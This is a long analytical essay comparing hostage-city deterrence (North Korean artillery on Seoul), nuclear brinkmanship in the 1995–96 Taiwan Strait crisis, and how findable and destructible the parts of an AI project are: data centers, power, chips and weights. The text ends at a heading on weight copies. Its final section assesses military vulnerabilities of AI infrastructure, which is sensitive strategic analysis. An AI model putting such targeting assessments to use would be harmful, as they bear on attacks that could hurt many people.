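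North Korea has about 432 guns and 432 rocket launchers that could hit Seoul from near the border. Anderson and Press assume that it keeps 70 percent of them near the border, that two-thirds of those are close enough to hit Seoul, and that 80 percent of the ones in range work. This leaves about 162 guns and 162 rocket launchers.

The RAND study *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett, 2020) counts nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centers. This count includes shorter-range weapons that can hit towns near the border, such as Paju, which is nine kilometers from the border and has one of the world's largest display factories (NBC Philadelphia, *Missiles aren't the only threat from North Korea*).

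About 23 million people live in the Seoul region, but not all of them are within range of North Korean artillery. In *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, a study for the Nautilus Institute, Cavazos (2012) estimated that the artillery could reach only about a third of the city. He put the rockets' range at just 35 kilometers.

### Why the casualty estimates differ

Cavazos, a retired American army officer, calculated the deaths from an opening volley at Seoul by multiplying the area in which a shell kills by the number of shells that explode and the number of people per square kilometer. He assumed that 700 weapons would fire 5,400 rounds and that a quarter would be duds, as in North Korea's shelling of Yeonpyeong Island in 2010. If each of the other 4,050 rounds killed everyone within 12 meters, about 29,700 people would die.

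In his summary, only two-thirds of the batteries fire and most of the city's people are indoors, but his calculation uses all 700 weapons and has no separate allowance for shelter. With two-thirds of the weapons, the same formula gives about 19,800 deaths. He estimated about 2,800 deaths for a volley aimed mainly at military bases, but the inputs he lists give nearly 3,700.

Anderson and Press use a similar formula but get about 2,600 deaths for an attack during a crisis, which they consider the most likely case. The biggest difference is that they assume each shell kills fewer people. They studied six German air raids on Britain, the siege of Sarajevo and a 2014 battle in Gaza, and found that buildings absorb much of a shell's effect. They assume that a shell kills 10 percent of the people within 10 meters. That radius is about twice as large as in their historical cases, which makes each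 shell at least three times as deadly as in those cases. Even so, this implies roughly one death per exploding round before people take shelter, compared with about seven in Cavazos's calculation.

They also expect most of the killing to end quickly. In their scenario, the first rocket volley kills more than 2,000 people almost at once. South Korean and American forces start firing back after 10 minutes, and two-thirds of the city's residents have taken shelter by minute 20. Far fewer launchers fire the next large volley, at 35 minutes. Cavazos estimated around 65,000 deaths by the end of the first day because he expected North Korea to lose only about 1 percent of its weapons an hour.

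RAND's scenario of an hour-long barrage on Seoul produces 87,600 to 130,000 casualties, but Anderson and Press note that only 6,620 to 10,680 of these are deaths and the rest are injuries. Each shell in this scenario is somewhat less deadly than in Anderson and Press's model, but the toll is higher because many more shells land on people who are still exposed.

International Business Times describes Seoul as the target of a larger RAND scenario, in which 385,000 rounds fired in an hour cause 205,600 casualties. To fire that many, each of the 324 long-range weapons would have to fire about 20 rounds a minute, but a Koksan gun can fire only about two every five minutes. Most of the shells would therefore have to come from shorter-range guns and land closer to the border.

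The Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (2017) cites estimates of 30,000 to 300,000 dead in the first days of a conventional war. It links these estimates to a belief that North Korea could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. In Anderson and Press's model, the 162 Koksan guns could fire about 65 rounds a minute after the first rocket volley.

A nuclear attack would be far worse than an artillery attack. 38 North's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo* (2017) assumes that North Korea fires 25 nuclear missiles at the two cities and that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the warheads explode on target. Under these assumptions, 400,000 to 2 million people would die if the warheads had the yields North Korea was thought to have at the time, and 1.3 to 3.8 million would die if they were thermonuclear. These estimates include only deaths from the blast, not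 from fallout or fire.

| Source | Attack | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cavazos | One conventional volley at Seoul | 29,700 |
| Congressional Research Service | First days of a conventional war | 30,000–300,000 |
| Barnett | One hour of shelling at Seoul | 6,620–10,680 |
| Anderson and Press | Shelling of Seoul in a crisis, until the guns are destroyed | 2,600 |
| 38 North | 25 nuclear missiles at Seoul and Tokyo | 400,000–2 million |

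The low estimate for artillery is the best documented, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the lethal radius were 15 meters instead of 10, Anderson and Press's model would give about 5,800 deaths. The model also leaves out chemical shells and attacks on the border towns. Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea's Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated* emphasizes that only 80 of about 400 rounds fired at Yeonpyeong hit the island, which suggests fewer deaths. But the rounds that missed fell into the sea, while a shell that misses its target in Seoul will probably hit another part of the city.

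### The plan to strike Yongbyon in 1994

In May 1994, North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have one or two bombs, but the country had never tested one.

Secretary of Defense William Perry had the Pentagon prepare a conventional strike on the site. In 2002, Perry and Ashton Carter, who had been one of his assistant secretaries, wrote in The Washington Post that they had been confident that the strike would destroy the reactor without spreading much radiation. But they had also expected it to lead to a war, which the United States would win with terrible losses. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, commanders told President Clinton that the first 90 days of a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties,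 not counting civilians.

Those figures covered an entire war against a million-man army, so Washington had more to worry about than artillery aimed at Seoul. American soldiers stationed in South Korea were also in danger.

Perry later said he never recommended the strike. He preferred sanctions, even though North Korea had said it would treat them as an act of war, and he wanted to send more troops before imposing them. On June 16, Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had offered to freeze the nuclear program. In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea shut down the reactor in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs.

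South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later claimed that he had talked Clinton out of an attack. But Clinton had not decided on one, and the agreement removed the immediate reason for it.

### The "bloody nose" debate

The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In July 2017 it tested two missiles that could probably reach much of the United States. President Trump then threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and in September it tested what it called a hydrogen bomb.

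By the winter, newspapers were reporting that some officials favored a "bloody nose" strike, in which the United States would hit a single target, such as a missile launch site, to show Kim Jong Un that it was serious. Supporters reasoned that Kim wanted above all to survive and would not start a war he was certain to lose. They also argued that waiting would give him time to build a missile force that could threaten American cities. H. R. McMaster, the national security adviser, doubted that ordinary deterrence would work on a government like Kim's.

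Victor Cha, a former White House official whom the administration had been expected to nominate as ambassador to Seoul, argued against a strike in The Washington Post in January 2018. He wrote that if Kim was too irrational to be deterred without a strike, there was no reason to expect a strike to deter him from retaliating. Cha added that a strike would only delay the weapons program, because much of it was deep underground in places the United States did not know about. He also warned that a strike would endanger about 230,000 Americans in South Korea, who could not be evacuated under artillery fire.

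Cha's first objection is strong against anyone who thinks Kim is irrational, but weaker against someone who expects a rational Kim to use a larger arsenal for blackmail. That person could consistently expect him not to retaliate against a small strike before he had such an arsenal. North Korea had good reasons to hold back, since firing would immediately reveal its guns' positions, and shelling Seoul would use up the threat that protected the regime from invasion. The two Koreas had also stopped after exchanging artillery fire at Yeonpyeong in 2010.

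But Kim might not have known that the strike was limited. Aircraft bombing one launch site could look like the beginning of a larger attack, and he might have lost his guns while waiting to find out. He also could not easily have ignored the strike. In 2007 Syria could deny that it had lost a reactor, because Israel kept quiet about bombing it, but the purpose of a bloody nose was for Kim, and probably the world, to see it.

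### Who would decide and who would die

Most of the people within range of the guns were South Koreans, who had no vote in the American decision. In a television interview in 2017, McMaster agreed that a preemptive strike would mean "human catastrophe", but said that Trump's first concern was to protect the American people. Defense One (2017) remarked that he did not say what this meant for the South Koreans. Senator Lindsey Graham said more bluntly that if thousands died in a war to stop Kim, they would die "over there", and that Trump had told him so to his face.

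President Moon Jae-in said in August 2017 that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, most South Koreans opposed a strike. The United States could have attacked without South Korea's consent, using bombers launched from its own territory and cruise missiles launched from ships, but it would then have started a war in which it needed South Korean bases and soldiers.

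At least 100,000 Americans, and possibly as many as 500,000, lived in South Korea, so North Korean retaliation for a US strike would have endangered Americans as well as South Koreans. A government finds it harder to disregard a hostage population that includes its own citizens.

### What held Washington back

American officials' own statements are the best evidence that North Korea's artillery mattered. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, told The American Prospect in August 2017 that there was no military solution until someone could show him how ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first half hour. "They got us," he said. The figure was absurd, since ten million is roughly the city's entire population. But an exaggerated threat can deter as well as a real one if the attacker believes it.

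North Korean artillery could hit Seoul in both crises, but North Korea's nuclear force was tiny or nonexistent in 1994 and substantial in 2017. US restraint in 1994 therefore can't have depended much on fear of nuclear retaliation. The expectation of a destructive conventional war explains it much better, although Kim Il Sung's offer arrived before Clinton had to decide whether to strike.

By 2017, North Korea's nuclear weapons were probably a greater danger than its artillery. A 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack that killed a million people would mean 10,000 expected deaths, nearly four times the toll Anderson and Press estimate for a conventional attack on Seoul that was certain to happen. Officials who believed much higher estimates of artillery deaths may have weighed the two risks differently.

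Diplomacy again ended the crisis before anyone tested the threat. The two Koreas began talks in January 2018, before the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and in March Trump agreed to meet Kim. A State Department nominee had told the Senate in February that, as she understood it, there was no "bloody nose" strategy, so it is unclear how close Trump came to ordering a strike.

North Korea's artillery seems to have made war look damaging enough that Washington preferred an agreement when one was available. This does not prove that the artillery prevented an attack, and it did not stop North Korea's enemies from planning one, making threats or imposing sanctions.

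### North Korea's nuclear force in 2026

The talks between Trump and Kim broke down in 2019, and North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) cites private experts' estimates that the North may have assembled about 50 warheads and has material for up to 90. In 2017 the usual estimate was 20 to 25 warheads. North Korea also appears to be building another uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

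American intelligence agencies believe that North Korea's intercontinental missiles can reach the whole United States. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that North Korea had ten or fewer of them and could have 50 by 2035. Retaliation for an American strike could now endanger the people who would order it, even if most of North Korea's warheads can only reach targets in Asia. A force of ten long-range missiles could still be vulnerable to a first strike, particularly if the United States found the launchers early.

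A North Korean law from September 2022 sets out when the country would use nuclear weapons, including in response to an imminent threat to its leadership. Given this law, Anderson and Press worry that if allied rockets destroyed North Korea's artillery within an hour and its frontline army began to collapse, Kim might use nuclear weapons to stop the war. In their model, striking the guns first during a crisis reduces deaths in Seoul from about 2,600 to 700, which gives South Korea and the United States a reason to attack early if they think war is coming.

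### Conditions for holding a city hostage

The city has to be close and hard to evacuate or shelter. The weapons do not have to survive long, because most of the deaths in Anderson and Press's model come from the first volley, before the other side can fire back. An attacker that could destroy the launchers before that volley would remove much of the threat, as Israel partly did with Iran's missiles in 2025.

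Threatening hostages deters an attacker only if the attacker values their lives, has its own citizens among them, or needs their government as an ally. The United States had all of these reasons to care about Seoul, but an attacker that mainly wanted to protect its own territory might have accepted the risk to the city.

A threat to retaliate is most believable when an attack endangers the regime's survival. To deter a smaller attack, the exposed side has to persuade its enemy that it might lose control or mistake a limited strike for an invasion. This gives it a reason to seem unpredictable, which can also convince the enemy that it is too dangerous to leave alone.

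## Resolve and capability in the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis

North Korea could make the damage from a war look greater than any likely gain from an American strike. China relied on a similar comparison over Taiwan, the self-governing island that it claims as its own territory. American forces were far stronger than China's in the 1990s, but Chinese officials argued that Taiwan mattered much more to China than to the United States, which would therefore take fewer risks over it.

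This claim is about the balance of resolve, meaning which side will risk more over the dispute. The 1995–96 crisis looks like a good test of it because the side with more at stake was also much weaker.

### Brinkmanship as a contest in risk

A government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute would be hard to believe, because the war would probably destroy it too. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it could more credibly threaten to do something that might lead to such a war. If it sends warships close to an enemy's coast or puts its missiles on alert, a mistaken report or a nervous officer could start fighting that neither government can stop. In such a contest, called brinkmanship, each step endangers both sides, and one side normally gives way when it finds the next step too risky.

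Powell turned this idea into a formal model. In a simplified version, the highest risk of disaster that a side will accept is:

stake ÷ cost of disaster

A side's stake, S, is how much better off it would be if it won than if it gave in. Its loss from disaster, C, is how much worse off it would be after a nuclear war than if it won. If holding out until the other side yields carries a risk r of nuclear war, it is worth S − rC more than giving in, so holding out is better as long as r is below S/C.

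Suppose the exposed side values winning at 20 units and would lose 200 in a nuclear war. It will accept up to a 10 percent risk of war. Its rival has a larger arsenal and would lose only 100 units, but it values winning at just 4, so it will accept at most a 4 percent risk. Once the risk passes 4 percent, the rival should give way, even though it would lose half as much in a war.

Military strength can reverse this result. If the rival could destroy enough missiles to reduce its losses from war to 30 units, its limit would rise to about 13 percent and the exposed side would give way first. Powell defines resolve as the whole ratio, so it depends on weapons as well as stakes. People who contrast resolve with capability usually use "resolve" to mean only the stake.

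If both sides knew all these numbers, the side with the lower limit would give way at once and there would be no crisis. But each side has to guess the other's limit, and every government has a reason to claim that it cares deeply. Suppose the rival in the first example thinks there is a 50 percent chance that winning is worth only 2 units to the exposed side, which would then accept a risk of just 1 percent. The rival can threaten to create a risk slightly above 1 percent. This gives it an even chance of winning 4 units for an expected loss of about half a unit, so the attempt is worthwhile. If the exposed side holds firm, the rival learns that it guessed wrong and backs down, but both sides have run a small risk of nuclear war.

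### From Lee's visit to the missile tests

On May 22, 1995, the Clinton administration agreed to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. This reversed more than 20 years of American practice. In April, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told China's foreign minister that a visa for Lee would be inconsistent with America's unofficial relationship with Taiwan. Congress had then backed the visit, by 97 to 1 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House.

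Ross (2000), in *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*, uses documents and interviews with American officials and Chinese policy analysts to reconstruct what followed. Chinese leaders saw the visa as part of a trend that included the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan in 1992. They feared that American support would encourage Lee to move toward independence, and China had threatened for 45 years to respond to such a move with force. Ross (2001), in *The Stability of Deterrence in the Taiwan Strait*, explains why this threat was credible even though China's air and naval forces were limited. Doing nothing after a declaration of independence would hurt China's reputation and might weaken its hold on restless regions along its borders.

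China recalled its ambassador and suspended talks on arms proliferation and human rights. In July it fired six missiles into the sea about 100 miles from Taiwan, and it held more tests in August. It also demanded a new joint communiqué restricting visits by Taiwan's leaders. The United States refused and offered only confidential assurances that it opposed Taiwan's independence. When Clinton and President Jiang Zemin met in New York in October, they spent little time on Taiwan.

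In November, shortly before elections to Taiwan's legislature, Chinese forces practiced an amphibious landing. American officials said nothing about it in public. They thought China needed to vent its anger over the visa, and they wanted Taiwan to learn that provoking China had consequences. Chinese leaders took the silence for a lack of interest and concluded that the next exercises had to be more provocative.

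American intentions were also hard to read. A Chinese analyst asked Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, how the United States would respond to an attack on Taiwan. Nye said it would depend on the circumstances, and noted that in 1950 the United States had said it would stay out of Korea and then quickly reversed itself.

### The carriers and the election

Taiwan's first democratic presidential election was due on March 23, 1996. By the end of February China had massed more than 100,000 troops in Fujian, the province across the strait. On March 7 it fired three M-9 missiles at target areas in waters off Taiwan's two largest port cities, one of them barely 20 miles from Keelung.

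Secretary of Defense William Perry told a visiting Chinese official that the tests were reckless and aggressive. Two days later China announced live-fire exercises. Perry wanted to send a carrier group through the strait, but other officials preferred something less provocative, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ships away from China's coastal weapons. On March 10 they agreed to send two carrier groups. The *Independence* went to waters east of Taiwan. The *Nimitz* set out from the Persian Gulf under orders to sail slowly, and got no closer than the Philippines. According to Ross, Chinese leaders knew about its deliberate pace.

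China fired a fourth missile on March 13 and went ahead with its remaining exercises. Lee won the election with more than half the vote.

Neither government seems to have come close to the limit of what it would risk. Chinese officials had assured Washington through several channels that they did not intend to attack, and American officials believed them. Perry thought China couldn't invade Taiwan and that attacking it would be "a dumb thing" to do. *Averting Escalation and Avoiding War*, a National Defense University study by Gunness and Saunders, also lists China's limited military capabilities among the reasons for the measured American response.

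### The nuclear balance and the remark about Los Angeles

In 1996 the United States had about 11,000 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, and China probably had a little over 200. Only China's DF-5 missiles, probably fewer than 20, could reach the American mainland. They used liquid fuel, and Wu's calculations for 2000 suggest that China could not have counted on any surviving an American first strike.

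Many accounts of the crisis include a Chinese threat to Los Angeles, but the evidence for it is secondhand. Chas Freeman, a former Pentagon official, spent five hours in October 1995 arguing with Chinese officers about the likely effect of military maneuvers in the strait. In January 1996 The New York Times reported on a White House meeting where he had described his talks in China. Participants said that Freeman had quoted a Chinese official as claiming that China could act without fear of American intervention, because American leaders "care more about Los Angeles than they do about Taiwan", and that Freeman had called the remark an indirect nuclear threat.

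Later reports identified the speaker as General Xiong Guangkai, a deputy chief of China's general staff. The Washington Times (2005) wrote that he had implicitly threatened to use nuclear arms against Los Angeles if the United States intervened. But Freeman, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gertz and Xiong*, says the newspaper version was garbled. In Freeman's fuller version, the officer recalled that the United States had threatened China with nuclear strikes in the 1950s, when China could not hit back. The officer said that China now could, so the Americans would not make such threats again, because they cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei.

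In Freeman's fuller version, the remark was a reply to American nuclear threats, which fits China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. A threat to destroy Los Angeles because American ships had intervened would break that promise. The fuller version is therefore more plausible as Chinese policy. But Freeman is the only public source for the conversation, and the participants' account of what he told the White House is closer to the threatening version. There is no public evidence that China's leaders had approved the remark.

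In either version, the officer was arguing that China didn't need to match the American arsenal, because a few missiles could threaten a disaster far greater than the American stake in Taiwan. If he also expected the United States to stay away, as the newspaper version implies, he was wrong.

### Who gained from the crisis

The evidence is mixed on whether American naval power ended the crisis by forcing China to stop. China skipped some of its planned missile tests, including shots that would have passed directly over Taiwan, and Ross accepts that the carriers may have made Chinese leaders more cautious. Many of those leaders had not expected the deployment. But China fired another missile and held more exercises after the United States had ordered the carriers to deploy. The carriers also can't have prevented an invasion in March if China wasn't planning one.

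The opposite view is that China won. Ross cites the scholars John Garver and Arthur Waldron among those who believed that China had coerced the Clinton administration into reversing its improving relations with Taiwan, and who wanted a tougher American policy. SinoInsider's *The 1995-96 Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2019) goes further, claiming that Washington turned its ships around after China threatened the navy with a "sea of fire". Ross's account contradicts this. American officials had already decided against entering the strait when they sent the carriers, and they uniformly denied a similar story that Chinese submarines had forced the *Independence* to move 100 miles farther away.

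Ross thinks both governments got what they wanted. China wanted the United States to stop encouraging Taiwan's independence. In 1997 American officials began to say publicly that they did not support independence, and in 1998 Clinton became the first president to do so. When Lee described Taiwan's relationship with the mainland as "special state-to-state" relations in 1999, Washington pressed him to modify his position. The United States wanted China and its own Asian allies to believe that it would resist the use of force. After the crisis, Chinese planners assumed that the United States would almost certainly intervene in a war over Taiwan.

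This seems the best of the three verdicts, although China may have gained less than it suggests. Clinton's public statement did not change what the United States did, and it was milder than his confidential letter to Jiang in August 1995, which said that the United States "opposed" independence. China did less well with Taiwan's voters. The pro-independence candidate fared poorly, but Lee won comfortably, and Chinese analysts widely believed that the carriers had helped him.

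The crisis is a poor test of whether resolve beats capability. In the brinkmanship model, both sides want the same prize and only one can have it. In 1996 China cared most about American policy toward Taiwan's status, while the United States cared most about its reputation, so each could give way on what mattered less to it. American conventional forces around Taiwan were also strong enough to explain China's caution without nuclear weapons.

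The balance of resolve can also differ between issues in the same rivalry. In *Navigating the Taiwan Strait*, Ross expects the United States to be able to deter a Chinese attack for decades as long as Taiwan doesn't declare independence. A declaration would make inaction worse for China, even if no weapons had changed.

### China's arms programs after the crisis

Once Chinese planners expected any war over Taiwan to involve the United States, they had more reason to prepare to fight American forces. In 1996, after the crisis, China began negotiating to buy Russian Sovremenny-class destroyers, whose Sunburn missiles could make the United States more hesitant to send ships. China also put more M-9 missiles in Fujian and worked on cruise missiles. Ross says China might have acquired these weapons anyway, but the expectation of American intervention affected how many it bought and how quickly.

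The naval strategist James Holmes describes China's later effort as building a "contested zone" in which American ships would be at risk. The weapons for this zone were meant to make a conventional intervention more dangerous, so that China would depend less on persuading Americans that it cared more about Taiwan than they did. China's nuclear force barely grew until much later.

The Pentagon reacted as well. It prioritized planning for a war with China, coordinated more closely with Taiwan's military and became more interested in missile defense. After successfully showing resolve, both governments bought weapons for the next confrontation.

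### Whether the larger arsenal wins

Researchers have tried to settle the argument by comparing many crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) combines the two explanations. He argues that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk and is more likely to outlast its opponent. In the formula, superiority reduces the harm from a disaster.

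In the same issue of *International Organization*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied compellent threats, which are meant to make a state change its behavior rather than to deter it. They argue that nuclear weapons help little with such threats, because the weapons are poor tools for seizing what the target refuses to hand over, and using them would have serious consequences for the state that used them.

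| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states, 1945–2001 | 210 compellent threats, 1918–2001, mostly by states without nuclear weapons |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads against the side with fewer | Threats by nuclear states against threats by other states |
| Measure of success | The state achieved its basic goals in the crisis | The target gave in to the demand |
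| Success rates | 54% with the larger arsenal, 15% with the smaller | 20% for nuclear states, 32% for others |

*The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter by Kroenig, reports an even larger effect, with states that have nuclear superiority over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. The raw success rates differ by a factor of less than four, so the tenfold estimate depends on his statistical model.

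Kroenig's sample is also smaller than it looks, because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and one side's victory often means the other's defeat. His percentages correspond to about 14 victories for the 26 superior states and 4 for the 26 inferior ones. If three of the superior states' victories had gone to their opponents, the count would be 11 to 7, which could easily be chance. So the coding of each case matters a great deal. The sample includes the 1995–96 crisis, and China counts as a winner or not depending on whether its basic goal was to change American policy or to weaken Lee.

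Sechser and Fuhrmann have more cases, but only 49 of the threats came from nuclear states. If the threats are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 25 percentage points worse for nuclear states to 2 points better. This is evidence against nuclear weapons giving states a large advantage in making demands, but it is weak evidence about crises in which both sides have nuclear weapons, or about using the weapons to protect what a state already has.

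Both results can therefore be correct. A state might find nuclear weapons nearly useless for taking territory from a non-nuclear neighbor but still benefit from a larger arsenal when it confronts another nuclear power.

Later research has not produced agreement. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev) responds to the 2013 articles by emphasizing a force's ability to survive an attack rather than its size. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) notes that the newer statistical studies conflict, while much of the research on individual crises finds little benefit from superiority. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that researchers get different answers partly because they pool crises that work in different ways. Superiority should matter more when one side could gain by using nuclear weapons first, and resolve more when leaders could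 easily lose control of events.

### Why crisis data mislead

States choose which disputes to turn into crises, so crises are not a representative sample of disputes. Suppose a state with a large arsenal has 100 disputes with a weaker nuclear rival. The rival cares little about 90 of them and quietly gives way. It cares a great deal about the other ten, so it contests them and wins five. A researcher who counts only the ten crises will find that each side won half and conclude that the larger arsenal made no difference, even though it may be why the rival gave way in the other 90 disputes.

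The data can also make nuclear superiority look more useful than it is. If states with large arsenals start crises mainly where they also have strong conventional forces nearby, they will win often, and analysts may attribute to warheads the wins that ships and aircraft produced.

Successful deterrence causes a similar problem, because it usually leaves no crisis to count. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before or after 1996, and Taiwan did not declare independence. Fear of war may explain both, but a list of crises leaves out the years when nothing happened. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data on compellent threats have the same limitation, since an easily frightened target might have given way before anyone made an explicit demand.

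Sechser and Fuhrmann used statistical corrections for this problem and still found no advantage for nuclear states. These corrections require assumptions about threats that states never made and nobody can observe. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* instead examines who starts crises, and finds little evidence that opponents start fewer against states with larger arsenals. This weakens the idea that superiority wins many disputes before they begin, although the study can't detect concessions that a weaker state makes without a crisis.

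### Conditions for relying on greater resolve

The exposed side's stake has to exceed its rival's by enough to make up for the greater damage it would suffer. If a war would do five times as much damage to the exposed side as it would to its rival, the exposed side's stake must be more than five times as large.

The rival also has to believe this. China had repeated its position on Taiwan for decades, yet it thought it needed missile tests to get Washington's attention. Such demonstrations carry some risk of war and can give the rival a new stake. The United States sent the carriers mainly because the tests had put its reputation in question.

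Finally, the exposed side needs some way to endanger its rival. However much it cares, it cannot win a contest in risk if its rival would lose little in a war. China's few long-range missiles made some danger to American cities conceivable, but only as long as American leaders doubted that they could destroy all the missiles.

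## Which parts of an AI project can be found and destroyed

In the nuclear cases, the weaker side hoped an attacker would fail to find or destroy something in time, such as a truck-mounted missile, a hidden bomb core or a gun within range of Seoul. An AI project is harder to assess because its parts differ so much. A data center is a large building that can't move, but its most valuable product is a file, which can be copied and stored elsewhere.

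That file contains the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers produce them by training, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Both need *compute*, or processing capacity, mostly from specialized chips.

A frontier project (one that builds the most capable models) also needs electricity, new chips, skilled staff and know-how. The table gives rough answers on whether each part can be found and destroyed.

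| Component | Can a rival locate it? | Can an attack disable it? | Time to replace | Copy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Usually, from public information | Yes | One to two years for a new site; less if other sites have room | Other sites, partly |
| Electric power | Yes | Yes, but the chips may survive | Days to years, depending on the damage | Backup generators; other power plants |
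| Chip supply | Yes, there are few advanced factories | Yes, but existing chips keep working | Several years for a new factory | Some factories outside Taiwan |
| Model weights | Only some copies | Only by destroying every copy | Very short with a copy; months of training without one | Usually several |
| Staff | Mostly | Partly | Years to train, less to hire | Similar people at other companies |
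| Know-how | Only partly | Hardly | Depends on how many people share it | Widely, including among rivals |

### The largest data centers

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates the size of large data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The next table shows its figures for November 2026. Power is the electricity that the computing hardware can draw. Compute is the hardware's capacity, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common older AI chip.

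| Site | Power (megawatts) | Compute (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

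Lists of large AI sites also go out of date quickly. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), by Clancy of the University of Maryland and Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, listed eleven from Epoch's data of early 2026, ten of them American and one Chinese. It put Colossus 2 at 279 megawatts, less than a quarter of the site's power in November. The list is background for a model of how countries compete in AI, which traces how a shortage of chips, electricity, water or staff could hold a country back and how a rival might make the shortage worse. The model is qualitative, so it doesn't estimate how much an attack would cost.

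The five American sites in the table have 28 percent of the combined power of the 99 sites that Epoch covers. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the database's share of global AI compute at only 44 percent in September, when it covered 86 sites. Colossus 2 therefore probably has only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute.

A company depends on fewer sites than a country does, but the leading companies still use several. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Companies also share sites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 alongside its owner, SpaceXAI, which builds its own models. An attack there would hurt two competing developers without completely stopping either.

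### How long a lost data center takes to replace

Colossus 2 was probably built nearly as fast as a data center of its size can be. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. The first 239 megawatts were running by October, and the site had about 946 megawatts by mid-June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion. A government rebuilding during a war might have more trouble finding workers and equipment.

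The United States would find it easier to replace destroyed chips than the building and its power supply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales grow steadily at that rate, a year of sales at the current pace adds about 92 percent (the natural logarithm of 2.5) to all the compute sold so far. Replacing 5 percent of the total would then take about three weeks of worldwide sales. Other customers have already ordered those chips, so the owner would have to outbid them or get a government to step in.

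The owner might recover sooner by moving its work to existing data centers. Epoch AI finds that a large part of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, although their share may rise substantially within a few years. If it does, a developer that loses a site will find less spare capacity.

### Electric power

A data center stops without electricity, but its chips can restart once the power returns. How long that takes depends on what was damaged. Many large sites draw on the public grid, but the biggest new ones increasingly generate their own electricity. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in 2025 are planned to run entirely off the grid. Colossus 2 gets power from gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Generating power nearby makes a site less dependent on distant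 power plants, but the turbines show up in the same satellite pictures as the data center.

China could probably replace lost generating capacity faster than the United States could. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that China added over 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. That is more than 30 times what the computing hardware at all of Epoch's 99 sites can draw. About 80 percent of the new capacity was solar and wind, which don't run around the clock. The United States struggles to get enough transformers and high-voltage equipment even in peacetime.

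### Chip supply and Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, the kind that do calculations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). One company, TSMC, earns 70 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and supplies Nvidia and AMD. The locations of its factories are public, and an advanced factory takes years to build. Losing them would slow the growth of AI compute and make every later loss harder to replace, but existing data centers would keep running.

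It is unclear whether the United States or China would suffer more. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate, based on how each economy uses chips, that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. That figure covers the whole economy, including cars and phones as well as AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online forum post, argues that a war over Taiwan would cut everyone off from Taiwanese chips but disrupt factories in mainland China less. This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI chips alone, because Chinese companies already supplied nearly 41 percent of China's market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites.

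However, China makes very little AI compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026. Even if a war cut Nvidia's output by 90 percent, what remained would be more than twice Huawei's. Huawei can't easily expand, because it lacks advanced memory chips. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of these chips in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

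### Copies of the weights

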